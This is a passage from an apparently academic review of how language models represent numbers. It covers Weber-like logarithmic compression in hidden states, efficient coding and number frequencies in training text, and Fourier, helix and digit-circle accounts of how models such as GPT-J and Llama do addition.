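Weber's law also requires the Weber fraction to be the same at every size. A model could meet Cacioli's criteria either by passing a statistical test of this constancy or by having an overall fraction in the human range. Llama's overall fraction was in the human range, so Cacioli did not run the test. In a separate analysis, the standard deviation of Llama's sensitivity across sizes was about 29% of its mean. The study therefore shows a ratio effect in two models but provides no direct evidence that their Weber fraction is constant.

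The models showed a ratio effect in one of two further tasks. When a short passage mentioned the two quantities, Llama was right 91% of the time and Mistral 86%, and both made more errors at smaller ratios. When Cacioli asked them to compare quantities such as 47% of 89 and 38% of 112 "without calculating exactly", Llama's accuracy fell to 58% and Mistral's to 69%, and neither showed a meaningful ratio effect.

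Mistral's results are hard to interpret because its answers depended heavily on the prompt. On pairs of plain numerals, it scored 50% because it always favoured one answer position. Cacioli concluded that the model represents size but cannot use it in comparisons. But in another part of the same study, also with plain numerals, both models answered almost perfectly (97.6% and 99.4%). When Cacioli tested the same version of Mistral on numerals again in the later study, it was right at least 99.9% of the time. Mistral can evidently compare numbers, so its 50% score reflects the prompt more than how the model represents size. The prompt may also have distorted its Weber fraction of 0.53.

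### Durations and distances

Cacioli also asked Llama and Mistral to compare durations and distances. Both models scored between 47% and 50%, no better than guessing, although their hidden states for these quantities fitted a logarithmic scale. Cacioli presents this as evidence that a model can have an orderly representation of size without being able to use it.

Another possible explanation is that the durations came in mixed units, so comparing 1 year with 200 days requires a conversion as well as a comparison. Cacioli found that the hidden states did not reflect the underlying quantity across units. Equal quantities in different units had less similar hidden states than different quantities in the same unit. The study plan called for repeating the test in single units if this happened, with every duration in seconds and every distance in metres. Cacioli did not run the repeat, reasoning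 that the models were already at chance and that the overall verdict would not change.

The mixed units also weaken the evidence for a logarithmic scale. Longer durations usually come in larger units, and each unit from seconds to minutes, hours and days is many times longer than the last. Hidden states that grouped expressions by unit, with the units roughly in order, would already look logarithmic over seven orders of magnitude. The representation that the models seemed unable to use may therefore have mostly encoded units.

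### Shifting hidden states along the size direction

To test whether the models use the logarithmic scale, Cacioli trained a probe to predict the logarithm of a number and shifted hidden states along the probe's direction during 200 comparisons. Shifts along ten random directions served as a control. The first attempt used plain numerals, which the models compared so reliably that the shifts could change little. Cacioli then repeated the experiment with quantities written in words.

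At layer 5 of Llama, the shift changed the probability of an answer by an average of 2.8 percentage points, 4.1 times as much as a random shift. Larger shifts had larger effects. At layer 23, where the distances fitted the logarithmic scale best, the shift had only 1.2 times the effect of a random one. The effect was also smaller than at layer 5, but its size is unclear because the article's text gives 1.1 percentage points and its table gives 0.1.

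Mistral showed a smaller contrast. The shift had 2.9 times the effect of a random one at layer 13 and 2.3 times at layer 22, where the logarithmic pattern was clearest. The effect at layer 22 was only 0.1 percentage points.

Cacioli suggests that early layers hold size in a form the model can compute with, while later layers organise it for predicting the next word. A simpler possibility is that the model has already finished the comparison before the later layers. Once attention has carried the relevant information to the position where the model writes its answer, changing the number's own hidden state is too late to affect that answer. Later layers could also use size along a different direction from the one the probe found. The probe had far more weights than numbers to fit, so many other directions would have fitted its training data equally well.

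In a later experiment by Cacioli, a shift along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers made Llama more confident in its comparisons when applied at layer 5 and less confident when applied at layer 8. The same kind of direction can evidently have opposite effects a few layers apart, so one successful shift does not establish how a model uses size in general.

### Does the noise grow with the number?

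In *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, Cacioli (2026) measured how much each number's hidden states varied across five sentences. This spread was a substitute for noise, since hidden states barely vary between runs of the same prompt. The data came from the earlier study and covered both versions of Llama as well as Mistral. Cacioli fitted the spread as a power of the number, n^a, and compared the exponent a with 1, the value for scalar variability.

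The exponent was negative in all three models and at all 16 layers tested, so the spread shrank as numbers grew. Along the main axis of the hidden states, which follows size, the exponent averaged −0.09 to −0.21, depending on the model. The spread would then be 44% to 77% smaller at 1,000 than at 1. In the full hidden state, after Cacioli removed the average effect of each sentence, the exponent was only −0.005 to −0.009, so the spread would fall by 3% to 6% over the same range. Cacioli describes the result as the opposite of the biological pattern, in which noise grows with size.

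But an exponent of 1 is the wrong benchmark for a logarithmic scale. If the spread on such a scale changes as n^a, the formula for the smallest noticeable difference gives

Δn ∝ n^(1 + a),

so Weber's law requires a to be 0. With an exponent of 1, an observer who needed a 20% difference at 10 would need a 200% difference at 100. The values close to zero, from the full hidden state, are therefore almost what Weber's law predicts. The steeper values along the main axis would be a real departure: a Weber fraction of 0.20 at 1 would shrink to between 0.05 and 0.11 at 1,000.

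People depart from the law in the same direction. Testolin and McClelland (2020), in *Do estimates of numerosity really adhere to Weber's law?*, reanalysed two studies that others had cited as support for scalar variability, one of people and one of rats, and found that variability grew less than in proportion to the number. They also drew on an earlier experiment in which people told groups of dots apart, where noise that grew as n^0.85 fitted much better than noise proportional to n. Dividing by n converts this to a logarithmic scale and gives an exponent of −0.15, well within the range that Cacioli found along the models' main axis. Results for animals vary even more. According to the meta-analysis *How animals discriminate between stimulus magnitudes*, animals follow Weber's law approximately on average, but individual results differ widely, and in a few studies discrimination became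 easier as magnitudes increased. Models and living things therefore differ much less than the title of Cacioli's article suggests.

It is also unclear whether the spread across sentences acts as noise. The spread correlated strongly with how often each number appears in text (0.83 to 0.85). Cacioli suggests that common numbers occur in more varied contexts and so have more varied hidden states. But smaller numbers are also more common, so this correlation alone cannot separate an effect of frequency from one of size. And a model comparing two numbers in the same sentence may be unaffected by how it would represent them in other sentences. The spread would limit its accuracy only if the model could not separate the number from its context.

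### Comparing numerals

Plain numerals provide the clearest evidence against Weber's law as a general description. In the first study, Llama and Qwen were right on 99.9% of numeral pairs. In the later one, Cacioli tested four instruction-tuned models with seven to nine billion parameters on pairs that differed by as little as about 10%, and they were right at least 99.9% of the time. An observer with a Weber fraction of 0.20 would be right on only about 64% of the closest pairs.

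*Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-3's confidence grew with the difference in size when it compared animals, but that it was too certain about numbers for any such effect to appear. A ratio effect would therefore have been hard to detect even in this older model.

A model can compare two numerals exactly without representing their overall size, by finding which has more digits or, if they have equally many, which has the larger digit at the first place where they differ. This method doesn't work for quantities in words or mixed notation, and errors in those comparisons depend on the ratio between the quantities. For example, Yuchi and colleagues used probes to recover the sizes of numbers in mixed notation, and comparisons based on those sizes were less reliable when the numbers differed by less than a factor of two.

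Llama and Qwen are therefore Weber-like in a limited sense. Their hidden states are compressed over wide ranges, and when they must work out a quantity from words, their errors depend on the ratio between the quantities compared. There is no good evidence that the Weber fraction stays constant as numbers grow, or that the compressed scale causes the errors. A Weber fraction of about 0.20 on quantities in words is also a poor guide to how precisely these models represent numerals, which they compare almost without error.

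## Why would training on text compress the number scale?

Small numbers are much more common in text than large ones. According to efficient coding, a theory from neuroscience, this difference alone could produce a compressed scale, because a system with limited capacity should devote more of it to the values that occur most often. Laughlin (1981), in *A simple coding procedure enhances a neuron's information capacity*, tested the idea on a cell in the fly's eye. Laughlin measured how often each level of contrast occurs in the lakeside vegetation where the flies live, then recorded the cell's response to each level. The response closely followed the cumulative distribution, which is the share of contrasts at or below a given level, so it rose more steeply over common contrasts than over rare ones.

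### Giving common numbers more room

Let p(n) be the share of all numbers in the text that are n, and let q(n) be the position of n on a scale from 0 to 1. As before, q′(n) is the slope of the scale, so it measures how much room the scale gives to numbers near n. If the noise has the same spread everywhere, the number of values that a system can tell apart near n is proportional to q′(n). Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, apply this reasoning to language models. They assume that training rewards telling numbers apart in proportion to how often they occur, so the best scale

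maximises ∫ p(n) · ln q′(n) dn, with ∫ q′(n) dn = 1.

Adding a little length to the scale near n raises the first integral in proportion to p(n)/q′(n). If this ratio were higher at 5 than at 500, moving some length from 500 to 5 would improve the scale. On the best scale, the ratio must therefore be the same everywhere. Since p and q′ both add up to 1, this means

q′(n) = p(n).

The position of n is then the share of occurrences at or below n, as in the fly's eye, and every tenth of the scale receives a tenth of the occurrences. If frequency falls as n^(−a), adding up the frequencies from 1 to n gives

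q(n) ∝ (n^(1 − a) − 1)/(1 − a).

This is a power scale with a compression exponent b of 1 − a, and it becomes ln(n) as a approaches 1. If a is greater than 1, b is negative and the scale is even more compressed than a logarithm. For numbers from 1 to 1,000, the scale divides up as follows:

| How frequency falls | Exponent b | Share for 1 to 10 | Share for 10 to 100 | Share for 100 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
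| Not at all (a = 0) | 1 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| n^(−0.77) | 0.23 | 18% | 30% | 52% |
| n^(−1) | 0 (logarithmic) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| n^(−2) | −1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |

The smallest noticeable difference is proportional to 1/q′(n), and so to n^a. Efficient coding therefore predicts Weber's law only when a is 1. With a = 0.77, an observer who needs a 20% difference to tell two numbers apart near 10 would need only about 7% near 1,000.

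Ganguli and Simoncelli (2016), in *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding*, derived the same relation for a population of neurons that each respond to a limited range of values. With a fixed number of neurons and a fixed total firing rate, the best arrangement allocates neurons in proportion to how often each value occurs, and neurons respond to narrower ranges where they are more densely packed. The predictions agreed well with measurements for two properties of sounds and three of images, although for the speed of moving images they had to infer from people's judgements how often each speed occurs.

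Wu and colleagues also found neurons tuned to particular numbers in all 17 language models they examined, which had 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. These neurons respond most to a number in the middle of the tested range, from 1 to 40. Other neurons' responses rise or fall steadily as the number increases. Wu and colleagues conclude that models only partly follow the efficient-coding prediction, because a single scale that rises and then falls would be inefficient. But their derivation is about the position that all the neurons encode together, not the response of each neuron. The efficient population in Ganguli and Simoncelli's theory consists of neurons with peaked responses, so finding such neurons in a language model does not count against efficient coding.

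### How often numbers occur in text

In *Cross-Linguistic Regularities in the Frequency of Number Words*, Dehaene and Mehler (1992) compared seven languages and found that number words become rarer as the numbers grow, with local peaks at reference values such as 10, 12, 15, 20, 50 and 100. They concluded that most of the decline comes from people representing numbers on a compressed scale, rather than from sampling, notation or the environment. If so, a model trained on human text may acquire a compressed scale because the people who wrote the text have one. The resemblance between models and people would then be weaker evidence that efficient coding arises independently in both.

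The rate of decline depends on what researchers count. Cacioli extracted 6,046,515 mentions of the integers from 1 to 1,000 from 500,000 documents in OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and obtained a = 0.773. Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2025), in *The compositional nature of number concepts*, counted number words from 1 to 99 in books and obtained a slope of −2.05 for English, or a = 2.05. Five other languages gave similar results, and numerals had nearly the same frequency profile as number words. Compared with a logarithm, an efficient scale would be less compressed for the OpenWebText counts and much more compressed for the book counts.

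A single exponent may also be too simple for OpenWebText itself. Cacioli found that the first digits of its integers follow Benford's law to within one or two percentage points. Under that law, about 30% of numbers begin with 1. If frequency fell exactly as n^(−0.773), only about 26% of the integers up to 1,000 in the text would begin with 1. Among integers with the same number of digits, frequency may therefore fall faster than the overall exponent implies.

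### Why the models' scale is more compressed than predicted

With a = 0.773, the derivation predicts a compression exponent of about 0.23, but Cacioli's fits to the models gave about 0.01. The step from 100 to 200 would be 1.7 times as long as the step from 10 to 20 on the predicted scale, but the two are almost equal on the fitted scale. Cacioli considers the corpus result close enough to support efficient coding, arguing that any a between 0.5 and 1.5 gives approximately logarithmic compression. That range is too wide, because on a scale from 1 to 1,000, the numbers up to 10 would take up 7% of the length with a = 0.5 and 71% with a = 1.5, compared with 33% on a logarithmic scale.

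The gap could come partly from how Cacioli measured the scale. If the numbers lie along a curved path through the hidden-state space, the straight-line distance between two distant numbers is shorter than the path between them. Measuring in straight lines therefore shortens the longest distances most, which could make the scale look more compressed than it is. But AlQuabeh and colleagues also found strong compression when they used PCA to measure positions along one axis. Their measure, β, is the ratio between successive steps at powers of ten. The predicted exponent corresponds to a β of 1.7, and PCA gave lower values in all six models.

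OpenWebText may also be a poor substitute for the text these models learned from. Meta, Mistral AI and Alibaba have not released their training data, and most of the gap would disappear if a were close to 1 in that data.

Cacioli suggests two other reasons. Transformers have no limits on energy or firing rates, which could let them compress numbers more than brains do. They also have to fit numbers into the same vector space as everything else they represent, which could force them to compress more. In Ganguli and Simoncelli's theory, however, total capacity changes the precision of the whole scale but not its shape, so neither a looser nor a tighter limit would move the exponent from 0.23 to 0.01.

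A different training objective would change the shape of the scale. If training minimised the average size of errors, which near n is proportional to 1/q′(n), the best slope would be proportional to √p(n). With a = 0.773, the exponent would then rise to 0.61, even further from the fitted value. If training minimised the average relative error instead, so that an error of 5 at 50 counted as much as an error of 50 at 500, the best slope would be proportional to √(p(n)/n) and the exponent would fall to 0.11. Minimising the average squared relative error would reduce it to 0.08.

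The range of numbers also matters. For number words up to 99, a is close to 2, and at a = 2 the square-root rule gives exactly a logarithmic scale. Efficient coding can therefore explain a logarithmic scale in several ways, so finding one only weakly supports the theory unless researchers fix the objective and the range in advance. For the sensory data, Ganguli and Simoncelli found that maximising information worked much better than an objective based on discrimination performance. It is less clear which objective suits a language model. Training penalises the model for giving the correct token a low probability, and if that token is 500, the penalty does not directly depend on whether the model favoured 499 or 900.

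### Comparing models trained on different text

A stronger test is whether compression varies with the training text. Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues counted the integers from 0 to 10,000 in four documented training corpora (*Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, ICML 2026). They then measured the number scale in nine base models trained on these corpora, using PCA to place hidden states on a line and a scaling factor β to describe their spacing. The scale tended to be less compressed (larger β) where the frequency of numbers fell more slowly with their size, which is the direction efficient coding predicts.

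The theory also predicts exactly how β depends on a. If β has the same meaning as in AlQuabeh's earlier work, it should equal 10^(1 − a), so a corpus with a = 1 should give a β of 1 and one with a = 0.5 should give about 3.2. Finding that models fit this curve would be much better evidence than finding only that β tends to rise as a falls.

Four corpora also give only four values of a, however many models researchers train on each. Even if β ranked the corpora in the predicted order, a random ranking would match that order one time in 24. The corpora may differ in other ways that affect numbers, such as how much code, mathematics or tabular data they contain. Awad and colleagues therefore describe their evidence as correlational.

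They also found that models with less compressed scales compared numbers more accurately, as measured by the probabilities they gave to the answers. This fits the idea that a less compressed scale leaves more room between large numbers. If the test pairs were spread evenly over the range, most would involve large numbers, so a scale suited to the frequencies in text would be poorly suited to the test. But more exposure to large numbers could also improve comparisons directly, regardless of the scale. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* cites *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022) as earlier evidence of a link between exposure and accuracy. That paper found that models did better at arithmetic with terms that were more frequent in their training data.

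### Other sources of a logarithmic pattern

Hidden states might record how common a number is, with no scale for its size. If p(n) is proportional to n^(−a), then

ln p(n) = constant − a · ln(n),

so an axis for the logarithm of frequency would also be a logarithmic axis for size, whatever the value of a. This would explain a fitted exponent near 0 better than efficient coding does. In *FoNE*, a proposal for a new way to embed numbers, Zhou, Fu and colleagues state that the embeddings of number tokens mainly reflect how frequent the tokens are. The variation in a number's hidden states between sentences also follows its frequency, as Cacioli found.

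Frequency probably does not explain all of the compression. Distances between Cacioli's frequency-matched nouns correlated at 0.41 to 0.66 with differences in meaning, but at only 0.04 to 0.17 with differences in frequency rank. An axis based only on frequency would also put round numbers such as 50 out of order, because they are more common than their neighbours. In the counts by Pajot and colleagues, the logarithm of size accounted for 82% of the variation in the logarithm of frequency, so such an axis should fit a logarithmic scale with an R² of about 0.82 between 1 and 99. The Qwen models that Fu, Li and colleagues tested had an R² of 0.93 to 0.95 over almost the same range.

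Digit count could also produce the pattern, although it influences Cacioli's distances less than size does. Like a pure frequency axis, it would give a β of about 1 for any corpus. The relation that Awad and colleagues found therefore counts against both explanations, unless it comes from other differences between the corpora.

Crowding in a shared vector space is largely compatible with efficient coding, since it would supply the limited capacity that the theory requires. But crowding alone does not explain why large numbers would be compressed more than small ones. It is also unclear how much crowding limits capacity, because a model can use other directions to separate numbers that are close together on the main axis.

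The contexts in which numbers appear could matter more than how often they appear. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) attribute the arrangement of months, years and places in model representations to how often pairs of words occur near each other, relative to how common each word is. They prove that simple word-embedding models will learn an orderly curve or circle if this relative frequency depends only on the distance between two words along some underlying quantity, such as time. Embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the hidden states of larger models matched their predictions.

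When the researchers removed all the statistics on how often months occur together, the months still formed a circle, because seasonal words such as "ski" also indicate the time of year. Numbers could likewise get their order from the objects, units and prices around them, even without statistics on how often numbers occur together.

Karkada and colleagues mention number lines as a case their theory could cover, but they tested it on time and geography. The theory would predict a logarithmic scale if how strongly two numbers are associated in text depended on their ratio, so that 10 and 20 were associated about as strongly as 100 and 200. If the association depended on their difference instead, the underlying scale would be evenly spaced. Cacioli and Awad counted how often individual numbers occur, which cannot distinguish these cases, so it would be useful to also measure which numbers occur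 together.

### Training on altered numbers

To show that number frequencies cause compression, researchers would have to change those frequencies in the training text and measure the resulting scale. Nobody appears to have published this experiment for a language model. In the closest one, *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 300-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of web text. In one version, they replaced every number with one drawn at random from the corpus's overall distribution of numbers. This kept the frequencies but removed any connection between a number and its context.

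Fu, Zhou and colleagues measured periodic structure rather than compression. With the original text, a linear probe could recover a number's last digit from its embedding with a score of 85, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. With the random replacements, the score fell to chance, although the periodic spikes, which come from the token frequencies, survived. At least one useful property of number embeddings therefore depends on context.

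Other experiments changed how often different numbers appeared in training but did not measure the scale. *Learning the greatest common divisor* (2023) trained transformers to find the largest number that divides two others. With evenly distributed inputs, most training examples contained large numbers, and the best model learned 13 of the divisors up to 100. When the inputs were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that one-digit numbers were as common as six-digit ones, it learned 48. The improvement could have come from more easy examples to memorise rather than from a change in the scale.

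In *The emergence of numerical representations in communicating artificial agents* (2026), agents learned to send each other messages about quantities from 1 to 5. Training them on more examples of either the larger or the smaller quantities had no clear effect on how complex the messages for each quantity were. But five quantities are too few to reveal much about the shape of a number scale.

The models trained on randomly replaced numbers could help separate the explanations. Context in their training text no longer indicates a number's size, so a logarithmic axis in these models would have to come from frequency alone. Testing efficient coding would require the opposite change, training on text where numbers keep their meaning but large ones are as common as small ones. Under the derivation above, a model trained on that text should develop an evenly spaced scale. If the model relies on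 digit count instead, its scale should still look roughly logarithmic over several powers of ten.

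## How do language models represent the exact value of a number?

Large neighbouring numbers such as 847 and 848 nearly coincide on a logarithmic scale, so a little noise can hide the last digit. Spacing numbers evenly would help, but on a scale from 1 to 1,000, neighbours would still be only about a thousandth of the scale's length apart, and an error of half that distance could turn 847 into 848. Remainders avoid this problem because neighbouring numbers have different remainders, however large they are. Divided by 10, 847 leaves 7 and 848 leaves 8, so a model that represents remainders can separate neighbours as easily at 847 as at 7.

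### Placing 47 on four circles

A periodic representation puts each number n on a circle that takes T steps to go round. The angle is 360° × n/T, and two coordinates, cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T), are enough to specify it. On cycles of 2, 5, 10 and 100, the number 47 and two of its rivals have these positions:

| Cycle length | Remainder of 47 | Angle of 47 | Angle of 48 | Angle of 57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
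| 2 | 1 | 180° | 0° | 180° |
| 5 | 2 | 144° | 216° | 144° |
| 10 | 7 | 252° | 288° | 252° |
| 100 | 47 | 169.2° | 172.8° | 205.2° |

On the short cycles, 47 is far from 48 but at the same position as 57. On the cycle of 100, 47 and 48 nearly coincide, while 57 is 36° away. If noise shifts every angle by up to 10°, the cycle of 100 still narrows the number to between 45 and 49, and the cycle of 10 still gives a final digit of 7, which leaves only 47.

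The cycle of 10 already gives the final digit, but the cycles of 2 and 5 are still useful because they tolerate more noise. Neighbouring numbers are 180° apart on the cycle of 2, compared with 36° on the cycle of 10. None of the four cycles separates 47 from 147 or 847, because 100 is a multiple of every cycle length. To tell these numbers apart, a model needs a longer cycle or a scale for overall size.

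### Fourier features in GPT-2

A Fourier transform rewrites a sequence of values as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each wave. Researchers can apply it to the values that one entry of the embedding takes for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the entry rises and falls with the final digit, the result has a spike at a period of 10. Such periodic components are called Fourier features.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied GPT-2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. They first trained it further on sums of two numbers up to 260, until it got 99.7% of new sums right. They then converted the output of each attention layer and MLP into scores for every possible answer. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers, while most MLPs also favoured numbers near 108. Across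 all the test sums, the strongest fast waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. (On whole numbers, a wave of period 2.5 repeats every five steps.)

A slow wave, such as one with a period of 520, has a broad peak and only needs to be high somewhere near 108. The fast waves then pick out the right number among its neighbours. To test this division of labour, Zhou and colleagues removed either the slow waves or those with periods of about 10 or less, and measured accuracy:

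| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Removing slow waves from the MLPs made the model's answers wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but left the final digit correct. Removing fast waves from attention caused errors of less than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly approximate the size of the answer and attention mainly supplies the remainder. But removing fast waves from both did far more damage than removing them from attention alone, so the MLPs must also contribute to the remainder.

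The waves came from the original training on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition from scratch, it developed no such spikes. It reached only 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. A smaller GPT-2 trained from scratch reached 54% accuracy, but with number embeddings taken from a model trained on text, it reached 100% in all five runs. They also found the same periods in GPT-J and Phi-2, which they prompted with a few worked examples instead of training further.

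### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined the cycles with a scale for size. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which the models got right 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time. They proposed that the hidden state at a number a is approximately

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)].

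The matrix C gives each of the nine terms its own direction in the hidden state. A circle combined with a straight axis makes a helix, or corkscrew shape, and here four circles share one axis. Only eight of the terms contribute, because sin(2πa/2) is zero for every whole number a.

The periods 2, 5 and 10 came from spikes in GPT-J's hidden states after its first layer. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose 100 partly because that wave was strong and partly because people count in base ten. They acknowledge that the spectrum is sensitive to the set of numbers: the spike at 2 appeared with 360 numbers and vanished with 361. (With an odd count, the transform has no wave of exactly that period.)

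The helix's linear term came from the main axis of GPT-J's hidden states, which was nearly linear from 0 to 99 and broke sharply at 100. Studies of other models and wider ranges found a scale closer to logarithmic. Kantamneni and Tegmark compared the helix with several alternatives, but not with a helix that had a logarithmic axis.

To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers replaced a hidden state with the one the formula gives for a different first number, then measured how much the score of the correct answer for that new number rose. The table gives the largest rise in any layer of GPT-J. PCA uses the first nine principal components, and the polynomial uses powers of a up to the ninth.

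| Task | Real hidden state | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the real hidden state. The circles alone had 82%, so the straight axis adds little on this task. The helix also worked for numbers left out of the fit, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. The helix and the circles also did better than the alternatives in most comparisons in Pythia and Llama.

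But the helix did worse than PCA on three of the other tasks. One of these, finding x when x − a = 0, only requires the model to repeat a, and there the helix had just 68% of the real hidden state's effect. GPT-J's hidden states must therefore contain something besides the helix that helps the model identify a number.

### Adding by rotation

Small transformers trained on modular addition, where sums wrap around as hours do on a clock, provided the model for the next step. In work by Nanda and colleagues in 2023, which *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) summarises, such a network learned to represent each number as an angle and to add numbers by adding their angles. This is known as the Clock algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J uses a version of it for ordinary addition:

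1. The hidden states at a and b each contain a helix.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token of the prompt.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, convert that helix into scores for the possible answers.

The third step could use the angle-addition identities:

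cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

For example, 47 and 36 are at 252° and 216° on the cycle of 10, with coordinates (−0.309, −0.951) and (−0.809, −0.588). For their sum, the angle-addition identities give a cosine of 0.250 − 0.559 = −0.309 and a sine of 0.769 + 0.182 = 0.951. These are the coordinates of 108°, the position of 3, which is the final digit of 83. On the cycle of 100, the angles 169.2° and 129.6° add up to 298.8°, the position of 83. The algorithm needs no separate step for carrying the 1 because the cycle of 100 already includes it.

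To choose an answer, the model has to compare the resulting angles with those of each candidate c. A simple way to score the candidates is

score(c) = sum over T of cos(2π(a + b − c)/T),

which adds up how closely the angles agree on the four cycles. The correct answer, 83, scores 4.00, while 84 scores only 1.12. On the cycle of 100 alone, 84 would score 0.998 against 1 for 83, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives this kind of near-tie as the reason a network needs several circles. The closest rivals are now 73 and 93, which score 3.81, and mistakes of exactly 10 are indeed common in GPT-J.

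The number 183 also scores 4.00, so something other than these four cycles must determine the hundreds digit. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, observed a similar ambiguity in Llama-3.1-8B. They copied part of the hidden state from the question "what is six months after August?" into addition prompts. This raised the probability of 14, the sum of 6 and 8, but also of 114. They suggest that counting months never requires the model to represent hundreds.

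### Evidence for the Clock algorithm

In some layers of GPT-J, the nine-term helix for a + b reproduced the effect of the last token's hidden state better than 27 principal components did. The inputs to most of the important neurons rose and fell with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of the top neurons with fitted waves and held all other neurons at their average values. The model kept about 75% of the performance it had with those neurons' real inputs.

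Kantamneni and Tegmark could not show how the MLPs turn two helices into one, and they present the angle-addition identities as a hypothesis. Other methods are possible, since some small transformers solve modular addition with a different procedure, the Pizza algorithm. The helix for a + b also had a weaker effect in Llama than in the other two models. The researchers suggest that Llama may use a different method because of its gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two values computed separately from the hidden state.

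Feucht and colleagues later examined those MLPs directly and identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer, which fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group adds to the directions in the hidden state that represent its period. Switching off all 28 reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer's MLP reduced it only to 86%. When they switched off just the two neurons with period 2, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity, as expected if short periods distinguish neighbouring numbers.

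The angle-addition identities require products such as cos x · cos y, which a gated neuron can compute directly because it multiplies two readings of its input. When the model added hours, days or months, one reading followed the first number and the other followed the second in about 17 of the 28 neurons. But in plain addition both readings depended on both numbers, so it is unclear whether Llama computes the identities as written.

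These results point to MLPs as the source of the remainders, whereas Zhou and colleagues attributed them mainly to attention. The two findings may be compatible, because attention could pass on remainders that MLPs computed. Zhou and colleagues measured what each component contributes to the final scores, and in GPT-J some late attention heads pass on a helix that earlier MLPs have built.

A model could in principle add numbers along a straight axis instead, but it would need great precision. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's hidden states with an R² of 0.997 and used it to add numbers. For sums below 100, fewer than 20% of the results were right, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. On an axis from 0 to 99, an R² of 0.997 still leaves a typical error of about 1.6. If the errors in two numbers are independent and follow a bell curve, the computed sum is within half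 a unit of the right answer only about 18% of the time.

### One circle per digit

Levy and Geva (2025) propose in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that models represent each digit of a number on its own circle. They trained probes on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to place each digit d at the angle 360° × d/10, and did the same in other bases. They trained the probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200.

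In base 10, the probes recovered every digit correctly for 91% of the test numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral, averaged over all but the earliest layers. In base 5, they did so for 67% and 72%, and no other base exceeded 16%. Probes that placed the whole number on a single circle of 2,000 steps were correct for at most 1%. Mistral receives each digit as a separate token, but Llama receives the whole number as one token, so it must have learned the digits from how texts use those tokens. The probes also transferred to number words. In Llama's best layer, they correctly read 69% of the words from "zero" to "fifty" without being trained on words.

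To test whether Llama uses the circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and rotated one digit's circle by half a turn. For the tens digit, this should change 375 to 325. The model gave exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time and came close about half the time, while shifting the number along a straight axis worked less than 1% of the time. But they had to multiply the flipped component by 19, and they acknowledge that the model may also store the number in other forms.

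The digit circles are closely related to the helix. For the units digit, the two are identical: both use a cycle of 10. For the tens digit, the digit account has a circle that moves in jumps, with every number from 40 to 49 at 144°. The helix has a cycle of 100 that moves 3.6° with each number, so

angle on the cycle of 100 = 36° × tens digit + 3.6° × units digit.

The angle for 47 is 144° + 25.2° = 169.2°. The numbers from 40 to 49 cover an arc from 144° to 176.4°, and the next ten numbers start at 180°. A probe for the tens digit can rotate the circle back by 16.2°, so that every number is within 16.2° of its tens digit's angle. The boundary between digits is 18° from that angle, so without noise the probe would read every tens digit correctly, even if the model contained only the smooth cycle. Half a turn also changes the number by 50 in both accounts.

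The two accounts differ at the boundaries between tens. If the tens circle moves in jumps, 49 and 50 should be much further apart on it than 48 and 49. On a smooth cycle, the two distances are equal, and a noisy digit probe should fail mostly on numbers ending in 0 or 9. High average probe accuracy doesn't show which account is right. The accounts also differ on addition, which needs a carry only if the digits are represented separately.

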